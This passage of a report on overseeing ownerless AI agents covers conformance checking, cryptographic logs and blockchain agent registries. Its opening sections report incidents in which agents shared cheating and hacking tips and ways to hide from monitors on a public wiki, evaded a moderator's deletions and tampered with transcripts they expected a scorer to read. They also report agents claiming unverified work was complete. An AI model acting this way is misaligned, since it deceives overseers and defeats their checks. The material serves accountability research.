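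OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search back through test and training runs, which Information Age says numbered in the billions. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The company said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

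The notice was an email sent at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it the following afternoon. The agency learned then, 84 days after the event, that there had been a breach and that an OpenAI model was responsible. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived, and the public heard on 24 September.

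(Dates for this case differ by a day between reports, mainly because of time zones. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* has the breach on 18 June and its discovery on 11 August. It also counts 84 days, but from 18 June to the arrival of the email. In Australian time that gap is 83 days.)

### DseWiki, May to July 2026

DseWiki is a German-language site for software developers that anyone can edit, but by 2026 almost nobody did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 20 edits in the previous decade. The programmer Simon Willison, summarising an investigation by outside researchers, dates the first agent posts there to 24 May. Nine days later, on 2 June, a moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. The agents returned on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits within a week.

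The agents used the wiki to share test answers and, as Fortune (2026) reports, tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began saving backup copies under names that started with ZZZ. Activity stopped by 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1–2 July. Reuters puts the total at more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts it at 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

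The moderator might have guessed where the agents came from, since about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. But anyone can choose a name like that. A group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, made the connection public. They found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and they rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. They published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, 95 days after the moderator first noticed the posts.

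OpenAI may have known much earlier. According to Fortune, the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or entities linked to OpenAI web addresses, and Willison presumes that the company shut the agents down. None of these accounts gives the date OpenAI found out. If it did act in June, its monitoring worked reasonably well, and the delay came because it told no one. OpenAI's statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* is consistent with this. The company had treated misbehaviour by its models largely as a research matter, to write up in publications, and had no standard for when to report an incident. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached twelve more websites.

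### Would an ownerless agent be harder to detect?

In these cases, none of the affected parties confirmed the source of the activity without OpenAI. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events and skilled staff, but couldn't name the model until OpenAI compared files with it. In the Medicare case, only the operator noticed anything, and it did so by searching records that nobody else has. If those agents had been running self-hosted models for a missing operator, Hugging Face might still not know who attacked it, and Services Australia might not know about the breach.

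An operator can also change what happens after an alert. OpenAI let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June. Under its new rules, as CyberScoop describes them, staff get an alert within 30 minutes, and the work pauses automatically if they don't resolve the problem. Such a pause blocks whatever the agent would have done next, but adding one requires someone who controls the agent's environment.

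But this is an inference from three cases at one company, and nobody can rerun them without the owner. Other cases, with or without an owner, may have gone unnoticed, and they could strengthen or weaken the inference.

The agents weren't typical either. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for its cybersecurity tests, including some that it believes would have caught the Hugging Face attack, and it was paying for a huge amount of computing. An agent with little money couldn't afford to run 1,200 copies of itself. It would probably do less damage, but its activity would also be less conspicuous, and conspicuous activity is how the agents on DseWiki were discovered. But it would have to buy its own computing, which would leave payment and hosting records that OpenAI's agents never created because they ran on their operator's machines.

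Having an owner did not always help either. OpenAI missed or misread several warnings, and it held the Medicare finding for a month. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in the company's monitoring of its own agents. The DseWiki researchers had no access to OpenAI's logs, but they went from discovery to publication within a week or two because the edit history was public.

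The evidence is therefore stronger on finding the source of an incident than on noticing it. Two of the three affected parties, one of them a single wiki moderator, noticed that something was wrong without the operator's help. An ownerless agent that did something similar would probably be noticed too, but finding out what it was and where it was running would be much harder.

### Models that suspect a test

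Outsiders who can't watch an agent directly might still find out which model it uses and look up how that model behaved in tests. Relying on those results assumes that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. This is hard to check because some recent models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. If a model did this in 96 out of 100 runs of an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, only the other four runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't mention a test.

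That figure wouldn't show that suspicion made the model behave any better. Testers could check by comparing runs with and without the suspicion, but only four runs would lack it, which is too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. The suspicion would also be useless as a warning sign, because a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the model's reasoning mentions a possible test would raise one in almost every run.

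The Hugging Face incident shows that agents may tamper with evidence when they believe it will be checked. METR found that the agents extensively researched how to edit and delete their own transcripts because they thought the ExploitGym scorer would read them. The scorer did not, but the agents' tampering left false entries in some of the transcripts that investigators later had to rely on.

When an agent runs a self-hosted model and has no operator, there may be no transcripts for anyone to read. The only direct evidence of how the model reasons would then come from tests done before its release, but the agent might run for years in conditions that give it no reason to think it is being tested.

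## What does a record of rule-following prove?

Some ownerless agents will leave a usable log. A vendor may have kept the text of every call, or, before disappearing, the operator may have arranged for copies to go to a third party. An investigator can then compare the log with the rules the agent should have followed. If the two match, the log becomes *conformance evidence*, a record used after the fact to show that behaviour matched an expectation baseline (here, those rules). The match may prove less than it seems to, partly because logs leave things out and somebody has to supply the rules.

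### Replaying a log

The basic method comes from process mining, which studies how organisations work by analysing the event logs of their computer systems. Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior* (2008), draw the correct procedure as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can happen only if a token is waiting in front of it. The step consumes that token and produces a new one in front of the next step.

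Suppose the automated newsletter buys articles from freelancers. The agent receives an invoice, a person approves it, and the agent pays. For one invoice, the log contains the receipt and the payment but no approval. A program replays the log through the diagram and counts the tokens:

1. The program produces a token at the start (produced = 1).
2. "Receive" consumes it and produces a token in front of "approve" (consumed = 1, produced = 2).
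3. "Pay" is next in the log, but no token is waiting in front of it. The program adds an artificial token and counts it as missing. "Pay" consumes that token and produces one at the end (missing = 1, consumed = 2, produced = 3).
4. The program consumes the token at the end (consumed = 3). One token is still sitting in front of "approve", so it counts as remaining (remaining = 1).

The score, which Rozinat and van der Aalst call fitness, is

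f = ½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced)

Here that is ½(1 − 1/3) + ½(1 − 1/3), or 2/3. A log that follows the procedure exactly scores 1.

When a log covers many cases, the formula adds up the tokens from all of them before dividing, so a serious problem may barely lower the score. In one of Rozinat and van der Aalst's invented logs, 51 of 252 high-value insurance claims never go to the expert who should have checked them, yet the log scores about 0.995. Each of those 51 claims has only one missing token out of eight consumed and one remaining token out of eight produced, so the high-value claims would score about 0.977 on their own. The log's 1,207 low-value claims, which all followed the procedure, raise the score further. The token counts at each step are more useful to an investigator than the score because they show where cases departed from the procedure.

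A perfect score can also be uninformative, because anyone can draw a diagram that permits every step in any order, and every log will score 1 against it. Rozinat and van der Aalst therefore add a second measure, appropriateness, which among other things penalises diagrams that permit much more than the log contains.

The method also discards any logged event that does not appear in the diagram. This is sensible for routine system messages, but if the diagram covers only invoices and the newsletter agent has also emailed ten thousand strangers, the method discards those emails before scoring. A separate figure, log coverage, gives the share of logged events that the diagram accounts for. Low coverage would be a sign that the agent had been doing something else.

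Token replay later became less popular than more advanced methods, but Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, found that those methods scale poorly and proposed a faster form of replay. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to AI agents that use tools. It gives an example of two runs in which an agent received the same prompts and reached the same answer by different steps. Checking only the answers would not have shown whether the agent had followed a required procedure.

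### When an expected event is missing

If the log contains no approval, perhaps nobody approved the invoice, or perhaps somebody did but it wasn't logged. Token replay gives 2/3 in both cases. Brömme's model of intrusion detection uses two judgements to separate these possibilities.

The first judgement is whether any observation matches the expected event. The answer is "true" if the details fit, including who acted, when, and which source recorded it. It is "false" if clear details contradict the rule, and "unknown" if something such as the person's identity is unresolved. The second judgement, visibility, is whether the sources that should have recorded the event were working at the time and covered events of that kind. Together, the two judgements put each expected event into one of four states.

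| State | When it applies | Example: an invoice that needs approval before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A record matches, and visibility was sufficient | The approval system holds an approval dated before the payment |
| Unobserved | No record matches, although visibility was sufficient | The approval system worked all day and holds no approval |
| Violated | Clear records establish something that the rules forbid | The only approval came from someone with no authority to give it |
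| Unknown | The match or the visibility is in doubt | The approval system was down that afternoon |

An Unobserved approval does not prove that nobody approved the invoice, since the operator might have approved it by telephone. Sources can also contradict each other, as in Brömme's example of an agent that reports a failed action although the gateway shows that the request went out and the receiving system shows that it arrived. If the rules already treat the gateway and the receiving system as sufficient evidence, the action is Observed, with a separate note of the conflict. The action is usually Unknown if no rule settles such conflicts.

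These judgements are harder to make without the operator, even when the log survives. To call the approval Unobserved, the investigator has to know that the approval system was running with none of its recording switched off. The operator would normally know this. If nobody else does, the investigator has to call the approval Unknown, and the same gap in the log is weaker evidence.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends this kind of reasoning from single events to general claims, such as a firm's claim that a person approves every external email. Zhao first makes the claim specific: before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a person had approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. In an invented case, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one such email, and the mail gateway shows that it went out,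 but the server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. To support the claim, the firm would need evidence that the records captured every relevant email and that each had a permission. If the server's log for that hour is lost and no other email contradicts the claim, the claim is undecidable.

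### Counting the events that should be there

In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much of the required evidence exists:

C = M / N_expected

N_expected is the number of events the rules require, and M is the number of those with at least one validated observation. Suppose the newsletter agent made 20 payments last month, each needing an approval, and the investigator can find 18 approvals. C is then 18/20, or 0.9.

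Now suppose the investigator has no separate list of payments and counts only what is in the agent's log. If the log has no trace of the other two payments, they are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so C is 18/18, or 1. An agent could even improve its score by deleting records. Brömme therefore insists that the denominator must not come only from the records under examination.

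An outside party can sometimes show how many records should exist. If the bank's statement shows 20 payments and the rule requires one approval per payment, there should be 20 approvals, whatever the agent's log contains. But finding all 20 would still not show that the records were complete, because the agent might have made other payments from an account the investigator didn't know about.

While an agent is still running, the count should include only events that are already due. If the agent has made 12 payments and has eight more scheduled for next week, the approvals for those eight are not missing yet. In the intrusion-detection paper, Brömme leaves events that are not yet due out of the denominator but keeps Violated and Unknown events in, so that an investigator cannot raise the ratio by excluding them.

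Agents' own accounts of their work are a poor basis for either number. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with the full logs of 5,115 sessions. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the agents' actions. A summary has to leave things out, and the typical session had 59 actions, but someone who had only the summary would have missed most of what the agent did.

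Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions in which coding agents did real work for one developer. The agents marked 322 tasks complete after editing files, and in 57.8% of these cases they had not checked the work between the edit and the claim. The work may have been fine, but marking it complete was not evidence of that. The study also found that 1.1% of the edits the agents requested never succeeded, though a log that recorded only requests would have shown them as done.

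Even a genuine log entry may have too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or what came back. The query counts towards coverage, but an investigator can't reconstruct it.

### Which rules a record can settle

Even a genuine log that is complete up to today won't settle whether some rules are kept, because the agent may keep running. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three verdicts for a program that checks a system as it runs: "false" if the rule is broken whatever happens next, "true" if nothing that happens next could break it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

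| Rule for the newsletter agent | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never email anyone who has cancelled | Yes, with one such email | No, because the agent may send one tomorrow |
| Publish the accounts at some point | No, because the agent may still do it | Yes, once it has published them |
| Pay nobody until a person has approved the budget | Yes, if a payment comes first | Yes, if the approval comes first |
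| Answer every complaint eventually | No, because an answer may still come | No, because the next complaint may go unanswered |

Rules that no finite record can confirm or refute are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 rules from a widely used collection of software specifications, and nearly half (the paper gives both 43 and 44) were of this kind. Adding a deadline often makes such a rule refutable. For example, a record can show that an agent broke the rule "Answer every complaint within seven days" if a complaint is still unanswered on the eighth day, but it can't confirm the rule for an agent that keeps running.

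A claim is also easier to verify if it covers a fixed period. With complete records, an investigator can confirm that in March the agent emailed nobody who had cancelled, because March is over. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, similarly treats each run as a finite sequence. It can determine whether one step came before another, whether a required response followed, and whether any forbidden step occurred. But it may be unclear whether an ownerless agent's run has finished, since an agent on a blockchain can restart whenever someone refills its wallet.

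Outsiders can therefore more easily show that an agent broke a "never" rule than that it kept one. One authentic email from a mail provider's records may be enough to show a violation, even if every other record is lost. They would need all of the records to show that the agent kept the rule. Violations are no longer easier to prove when they are omissions, such as a missing approval, because outsiders must then show that the approval would have been in the records if it existed.

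### How often the checks catch something

Brömme's two papers are conceptual and report no detection rates. Other researchers measured similar checks in 2026, but on test tasks and recorded runs. None of these studies involved an agent whose operator had disappeared.

Comparing an agent's actual steps with the expected ones is easier than describing both accurately. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as skipped checks and steps in the wrong order. Given accurate descriptions of the expected and actual steps, their method found every error, while language models that judged the same material missed many. The method was less reliable when a language model had to extract the steps first, and Singh and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee compliance.

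Real logs often lack the information the rules refer to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five general rules to recorded runs from existing tests of agent security. Each rule requires approval or consent before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something or sending money. The check flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in the STAC collection and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks in the AgentDojo collection, but it also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs.

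The false alarms occurred mostly because the AgentDojo logs contained no approvals. Every payment therefore looked unapproved, and the check in effect flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, it caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

False alarms at this rate would overwhelm an investigator if harmful runs were rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 runs are harmful. At the overall AgentDojo rates, the check would flag 7 of those and about 290 of the 990 harmless ones, so only one alert in 42 would be real. An operator could dismiss many of the false alarms by looking up who approved what, but an outsider may have no way to do that. Kekatos and colleagues think the general rules are suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

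In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the check would have flagged a step before the final harmful one. In another 17.7%, it would have flagged only the final step. It would have missed the remaining attacks.

Better records improve detection. The system in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) detected 63.6% of rule violations from agents' ordinary output, and 79.8% when the agents also produced structured records of matters such as user consent. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a monitor looked for violations that build up over several individually permitted steps. It caught 86.2% with full records, 63.8% with partial records, and 20% when it did not track what had accumulated.

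These tests used different tasks, so their results don't show which method is best. The figure for partial records is probably the most relevant to an ownerless agent, but that agent's records could easily be worse than those in the test. Somebody also has to get the agent to produce structured records, and it may be too late to do that after the operator has gone.

### What a clean record leaves open

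The newsletter agent may still be doing harm even if an investigator finds every required event and no forbidden ones. If its rules cover invoices and mailing lists but don't mention medical advice, it could publish dangerous advice every week without breaking any of them. Zhao notes that records of this kind do not show whether an agent followed rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information. They show that the agent sent an attachment to a certain address, but someone still has to read the attachment to find out whether it contains identifying information.

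Acceptable steps can also combine to cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compares two interfaces for approving agents' actions. When a violation depended on several steps, each interface led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. A log would show all of these as properly approved.

A clean record reveals little about what an agent or a person intended. An agent that obeys because it expects an inspection can leave the same log as one that would obey anyway. In Zhao's email example, the click shows that somebody used a particular user's account to confirm the email, but not what that person understood or wanted. A bad record does not establish malice either, because it may be a false alarm. Brömme lists late records, incomplete rules and legitimate adaptation among the causes of false alarms.

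A log cannot rule out actions that nobody recorded. If an agent running a newsletter opened a second email account, the first account's records could still show perfect compliance. Investigators can look for traces elsewhere, but only in places they know about.

Finally, following the rules is different from obeying the law. An agent can follow unlawful rules, or break a company rule that is stricter than the law. In Brömme's account, a mismatch could support a later legal assessment, which someone else would have to carry out.

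The checking program may also be faulty or compromised, and Brömme's evidence-model paper leaves open who should assess it. If the checker shares machines and keys with the agent, an intruder could make it issue a false finding that looks valid. Brömme recommends separate keys, an independent path for the records, and people who occasionally compare the findings with the underlying records, all of which an operator would normally arrange.

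### Who writes the rules when the operator has gone?

Each of these checks needs an expectation baseline, which normally comes from the operator. Brömme wants every rule in the baseline to have an identifiable issuer or owner, a version, a period in which it applies, and a record of who authorised it.

An operator who dies leaves behind the last version of the rules, which may work well at first. But if those rules require the operator's approval for every payment, every payment after the death will break them, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Rozinat and van der Aalst point out that a mismatch may mean either that the behaviour is wrong or that the rules are out of date, and that someone who knows the business has to decide which. Here that person is dead, so new rules would have to come from somewhere else. The obvious candidates are the agent, a contract, a platform and the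 law.

The agent could write its own rules, but this is the weakest option. Kaptein and colleagues call checks inside an agent "self-regulation" rather than governance, because nobody else can inspect, change or enforce them without going through the agent. The agent could also adopt rules that permit everything and score 1 for compliance. Brömme's model offers no meaningful assurance if the same adversary controls the agent, the sources that observe it, and the rules.

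A less direct method is to learn the rules from the agent's past behaviour. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact models of normal agent behaviour from examples of acceptable runs only, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. An investigator could build such a model from the months before the operator disappeared and check whether the agent changed afterwards, which could reveal that a newsletter had gradually become fraudulent. But somebody has to judge whether the earlier runs were acceptable, because if the newsletter spammed strangers from its first day, the model would count spam as normal.

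The rules in a contract come from someone other than the agent. A customer who pays for a weekly market report can specify its length, deadline and price, and has both a reason to check the report and a copy of it. An insurer could also make cover depend on rules about the agent's conduct. But a contract doesn't protect people who haven't signed it, such as strangers who receive the agent's emails. Its exceptions can also be hard to check automatically. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* reports that ambiguous exceptions can cause false alarms. When an agent has no owner, the operator who could have explained what an exception meant is gone.

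Platform terms are probably the most practical substitute. A mail provider can limit how many strangers a customer may contact, date each version of the rule, and check compliance against records the agent does not write. It needs no help from the operator, and it can refuse service to a customer who breaks the rule. But it sees only what happens on its own service, and it writes its terms mainly to protect itself. If an agent moves to another provider, the first provider's rules no longer apply to it, and the records of its earlier activity stay with the first provider.

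A law against fraud, for example, still applies after an agent's operator dies or the agent changes provider, but it is difficult to turn the law into something a program can check. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) expresses selected legal requirements as precise rules about events, such as the erasure of a person's data or a disclosure about that person. The paper presents the same policy in several programming and logical languages so that an outside auditor could run it separately. Two of the versions gave the same verdict on all 720 test records, but both could contain the same misreading of the law.

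Many legal duties also depend on somebody to carry them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which is guidance, not law, similarly assigns the work of keeping agents auditable to three parties. Developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent. An ownerless agent may still have a developer, but nobody in the other two roles.

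Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao observes that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A regulator could publish checkable rules and say which records count as evidence. For the newsletter, the rules might cover fraud, spam and personal data, but they would not cover the operator's private decisions, such as how much to spend on articles or when to close the newsletter down.

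## Can cryptographic proof and public registries replace an operator's word?

If there is no operator to ask about a doubtful record, the record has to be convincing on its own. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record, or that a particular program produced it, but each technique requires the investigator to trust something other than the operator.

### What a single record can prove

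Suppose the newsletter's log contains this record: "6 September, 15:55. The operator approves payment of £40 for invoice 17." The operator has since died, and the heirs want to know whether the approval is genuine.

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing £40 to £400 gives a different one. If the heirs have a hash from September, they can calculate it again and compare the two. This works only if whoever altered the record couldn't also replace the old hash. The format has to be the same too, because writing "3:55 pm" instead of "15:55" changes the hash just as fraud would. A match shows that the record is unchanged, but it may have been false from the start. Each record can also include the hash of the one before it, so that deleting a record from the middle of the log leaves a visible break, though this doesn't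 reveal events that were never logged.

The operator creates a *signature* on a record with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact record. The heirs still have to establish that the key was the operator's and that nobody else had it. As Brömme points out, a valid signature can come from a compromised key. If the operator left the key on the newsletter's server, the agent could have approved its own payments and continued to do so after the operator died.

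A *public timestamp* shows that a record existed by a certain time. The operator publishes the record's hash somewhere that nobody can edit unnoticed, such as a blockchain. If the hash appeared at 16:00 and the bank made the payment at 16:10, the approval existed before the payment. If the hash appeared at 17:00, somebody could have written the record after the payment and backdated it to 15:55. Publishing hashes in batches is cheaper but makes it more likely that a hash will appear only after the payment. An agent with the operator's key could also cheat by publishing the hashes of both an approval and a refusal, then revealing whichever suited it later.

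*Attestation* is a signed statement, usually from hardware, about which code was running on a machine. A sealed processor like the ones Spore.fun's agents use calculates a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The heirs can compare this hash with that of the published payment program. If the two match, the published program was running when the processor made the statement. The heirs have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design, and attackers have extracted keys from such chips. Attestation also doesn't show whether the operator read the invoice before approving it.

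### Checking an agent without trusting its host

Whoever controls the machine that runs an agent's software is its *host*. This may be the operator, but once the operator has gone it may be a company or a stranger. A host can swap the model, change the inputs or write the agent's messages itself. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents to make money. Their proposal, verifiable execution traces (VET), would let a stranger check an agent's output without trusting the host:

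1. Somebody publishes an *agent identity document*, which lists the agent's model and tools and explains how to check each one. The hash of this document is the agent's identity.
2. Whenever the agent calls its model or a tool, the host obtains a proof of what went out and what came back.
3. The host attaches these proofs to the agent's output.
4. The stranger checks every proof against the identity document, makes sure that the steps fit together, and confirms that the output appears among them.

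For calls to a model vendor, the proof comes from a notary, an outside server that helps set up the encrypted connection. The host can't complete the connection without the notary, but the notary never sees the text. Afterwards, the notary signs a code that commits the host to that exact exchange, so the host can't invent a different reply. The host can still hide parts of the exchange, such as its password, when it shows the rest to a stranger. Requests for public information, such as prices, can be sent faster through a sealed processor, which attests to the exchange but can also read it.

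Grigor and colleagues tested this with a trading agent called VeriTrade. It fetched market data through sealed hardware, queried Claude Haiku 4.5 for trading decisions over a notarised connection, and attached a trace to each decision. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through sealed hardware.

They describe the slowdown from notarising as typically less than threefold, which holds for the first message of a conversation. By the 32nd message, four of the five models tested took more than three times as long as they did without a notary, and the fastest model took almost eight times as long. This delay would probably matter little for a weekly newsletter. The tests did not measure resistance to cheating.

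A notarised reply shows what the vendor's server sent, but not how the server computed it. Mathematical proofs of the computation exist, but they take far longer to produce. Producing one for a network with only 61,000 weights took about 15 seconds per unit of output, while a whole notarised call to a model with eight billion weights took about three seconds.

A self-hosted model has no vendor connection to notarise. It could instead run inside sealed hardware, which Grigor and colleagues estimate would slow it by at most about 30%. But an operator who wants to stay hidden has little reason to set this up.

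With VET, the stranger has to trust other parties instead of the host. VeriTrade's traces are reliable only if the price website reports true prices, the vendor's server runs the model the vendor says it runs, and the notary keeps its signing key safe. The market data also depends on the sealed hardware. If the website reports a false price, the trace will still accurately record that the agent traded on it.

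The host can still withhold outputs, or perhaps ask the model the same question ten times and publish only the answer it likes, with a valid proof. It can also pass off an old proof as new, because VET doesn't yet guarantee that a proof is recent. Grigor and colleagues therefore say they have authenticated outputs but not achieved independence from the host.

VET's main advantage for an ownerless agent is that the agent's identity doesn't depend on a person. The identity is tied to an exact configuration, though, so if the vendor retires the newsletter's model and the agent switches to another, its identity document and hash have to change. With no operator to vouch for the new document, a stranger may be unable to tell an upgrade from an impostor. An agent that rewrites its own code would probably have this problem repeatedly.

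### Which code ran, and what it did

Suppose the newsletter agent's code makes it email every address it can find. Attestation would correctly show that this code was running, and a trace would correctly show that the emails came from the agent, but neither would stop it from spamming ten thousand strangers.

Publishing the code helps less than it would with ordinary software, because what a language model does also depends on the text it receives. The same program might produce harmless text one week and libel somebody the next.

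Proof of which code ran can be good evidence of behaviour when a rule is simple enough to program. If the published code removes cancelled subscribers from every mailing, proof that it ran makes it likely those subscribers received nothing, provided the list of cancellations was right. But nobody can write a similar filter that reliably removes every false statement from an article.

An agent can also prove who it is without having permission to act. In the developers' forum thread *ERC-8004*, someone who builds payment software for agents says they had to add a separate human-controlled check on whether an agent may spend money. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, warns that an agent can pass every check on authorisation and payment and still depart from what it agreed to do.

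### What the public registries contain

A stranger who wants to check an agent first has to find its identity and its history. ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping both on Ethereum and similar blockchains, with no central company in charge. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* sets out three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, which belongs to a wallet and links to a file describing the agent and how to reach it.
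- The Reputation Registry collects ratings from clients.
- The Validation Registry would hold the results of independent checks, such as attestations or repeat runs of the agent's work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings. They also downloaded the files that the entries linked to and examined payments.

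| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues checked only that the files declared the services, although the study's abstract calls them "live". ASPERN, a commercial tracker that counts 941,317 registrations, did try to contact agents' servers and got responses from 683 of the 2,579 it tried.

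An empty registration doesn't necessarily mean an abandoned agent. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to a file, and many of these may only have reserved a number. Platforms also register agents in bulk. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 registrations on Base and transferred nearly all of them to other wallets.

The ratings are a more serious problem. An agent's owner isn't allowed to rate it but can get around the ban by opening another wallet. Anyone else can rate the agent without having used it. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

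A single rating can do a lot of damage because the registry's own summary function takes a plain average, and ratings don't have to fall between 0 and 100. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, someone who wants to move the average to t can submit one rating of

x = (n + 1)t − nm

Suppose the newsletter has four ratings that average 80. A rival can reduce its average to zero with a single rating of −320, which cancels the other ratings' total of 320. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would do the same to the most-rated agent in their data, which had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9.

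Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this attack but not a slower one, since four ratings of 100 would still raise the newsletter's average from 80 to 90. Among agents whose ratings appeared to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent needed only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90. On Base, the median cost of submitting a rating was about a quarter of a cent.

The standard doesn't recommend the plain average. It warns about fake reviewers and relies on outside services to filter them out, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems needed for this did not yet exist.

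To find coordinated reviewers, the study looked for wallets that had received their first money from the same source. A shared source is evidence of coordination but doesn't prove it, because unrelated customers of a cryptocurrency exchange might also receive their first funds from one wallet. But the behaviour of some groups is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets did nothing else. On BNB Smart Chain, which had 76 reviewers, 20 linked wallets wrote about three-quarters of the ratings.

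Among agents that still had some feedback after the flagged ratings were removed, those ratings had raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain agent's by about 9.

The Validation Registry could supply better evidence, but it probably hasn't launched on a main network yet. Quicknode (2026) listed it as "mainnet pending" in April, and Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed main-network deployment by 13 May. 0G Labs (2026) reports that only the identity and reputation registries went live when the official contracts were extended to its blockchain in June. *ERC-8004* also mentions revisions to the Validation Registry.

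Developers have built ways of checking agents' results on test networks. *ERC-8004* describes one design in which an agent puts down a deposit before it delivers a result. Anyone can then dispute the result for at least 24 hours. If someone does, the two sides repeatedly narrow down the part of the calculation they disagree about. For a calculation with four billion steps, they need about 11 rounds to find a single disputed step, which a program can then check. The loser forfeits the deposit. This could settle whether an agent calculated something correctly, but not whether it should have taken an action such as sending an email.

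The standard also leaves open who does the checking. *ERC-8294*, a proposed extension, notes that a single validator's result is worthless if the validator takes a bribe or colludes with the agent. *RAILS* adds that the registry determines where a result goes but not how it is produced or what standard it has to meet.

### Records that anyone can recompute

In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) makes the case for doing without a central authority. Any authority that certifies a record may eventually disappear or become unreliable. People leave or lose their keys, companies get bought, and even a blockchain can halt or split. If the data and the rule for judging it are public, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. This is especially attractive for an ownerless agent, because the person who would have certified its records is already gone.

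But somebody still has to decide what goes into the calculation. Kroehl considers the case of a marketplace that admits some agents and excludes others. The proposed system publishes data about the participants who rely on its rules and tests five conditions:

- At least 31 days have passed since the thresholds were published, with no valid objection.
- At least 101 participants have passed a filter for fake identities.
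- They fall into at least four independent groups.
- No participant has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No group has more than 33%.

All five have to hold. The system works out the groups from who endorses whom rather than from self-reported information, so 101 wallets with the same few endorsers wouldn't count as independent.

This is stricter than ERC-8004's average, which one wallet can change. But Kroehl works for the company that built the system. The system has run since March 2026 with only dozens of agents, its registry still depends on the company, and the network-wide part isn't yet in force. Nobody has tested the filter against a large attack. The five conditions concern who participates and how much weight each participant has, so meeting them wouldn't show that any particular agent had behaved well.

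The ERC-8004 study supports part of Kroehl's case. Xiong and colleagues could trace the money behind thousands of reviews because the transactions were public, which would be difficult with ratings on a company's private platform. But anyone could recompute ERC-8004's public averages exactly and still be misled, because the underlying ratings were unreliable.

Recomputing also requires the data to survive. On Base, 27% of agents linked to a description on an ordinary website, which may disappear if nobody pays to host it. BNB Smart Chain is less vulnerable because 81% of its agents put the description in the link itself.

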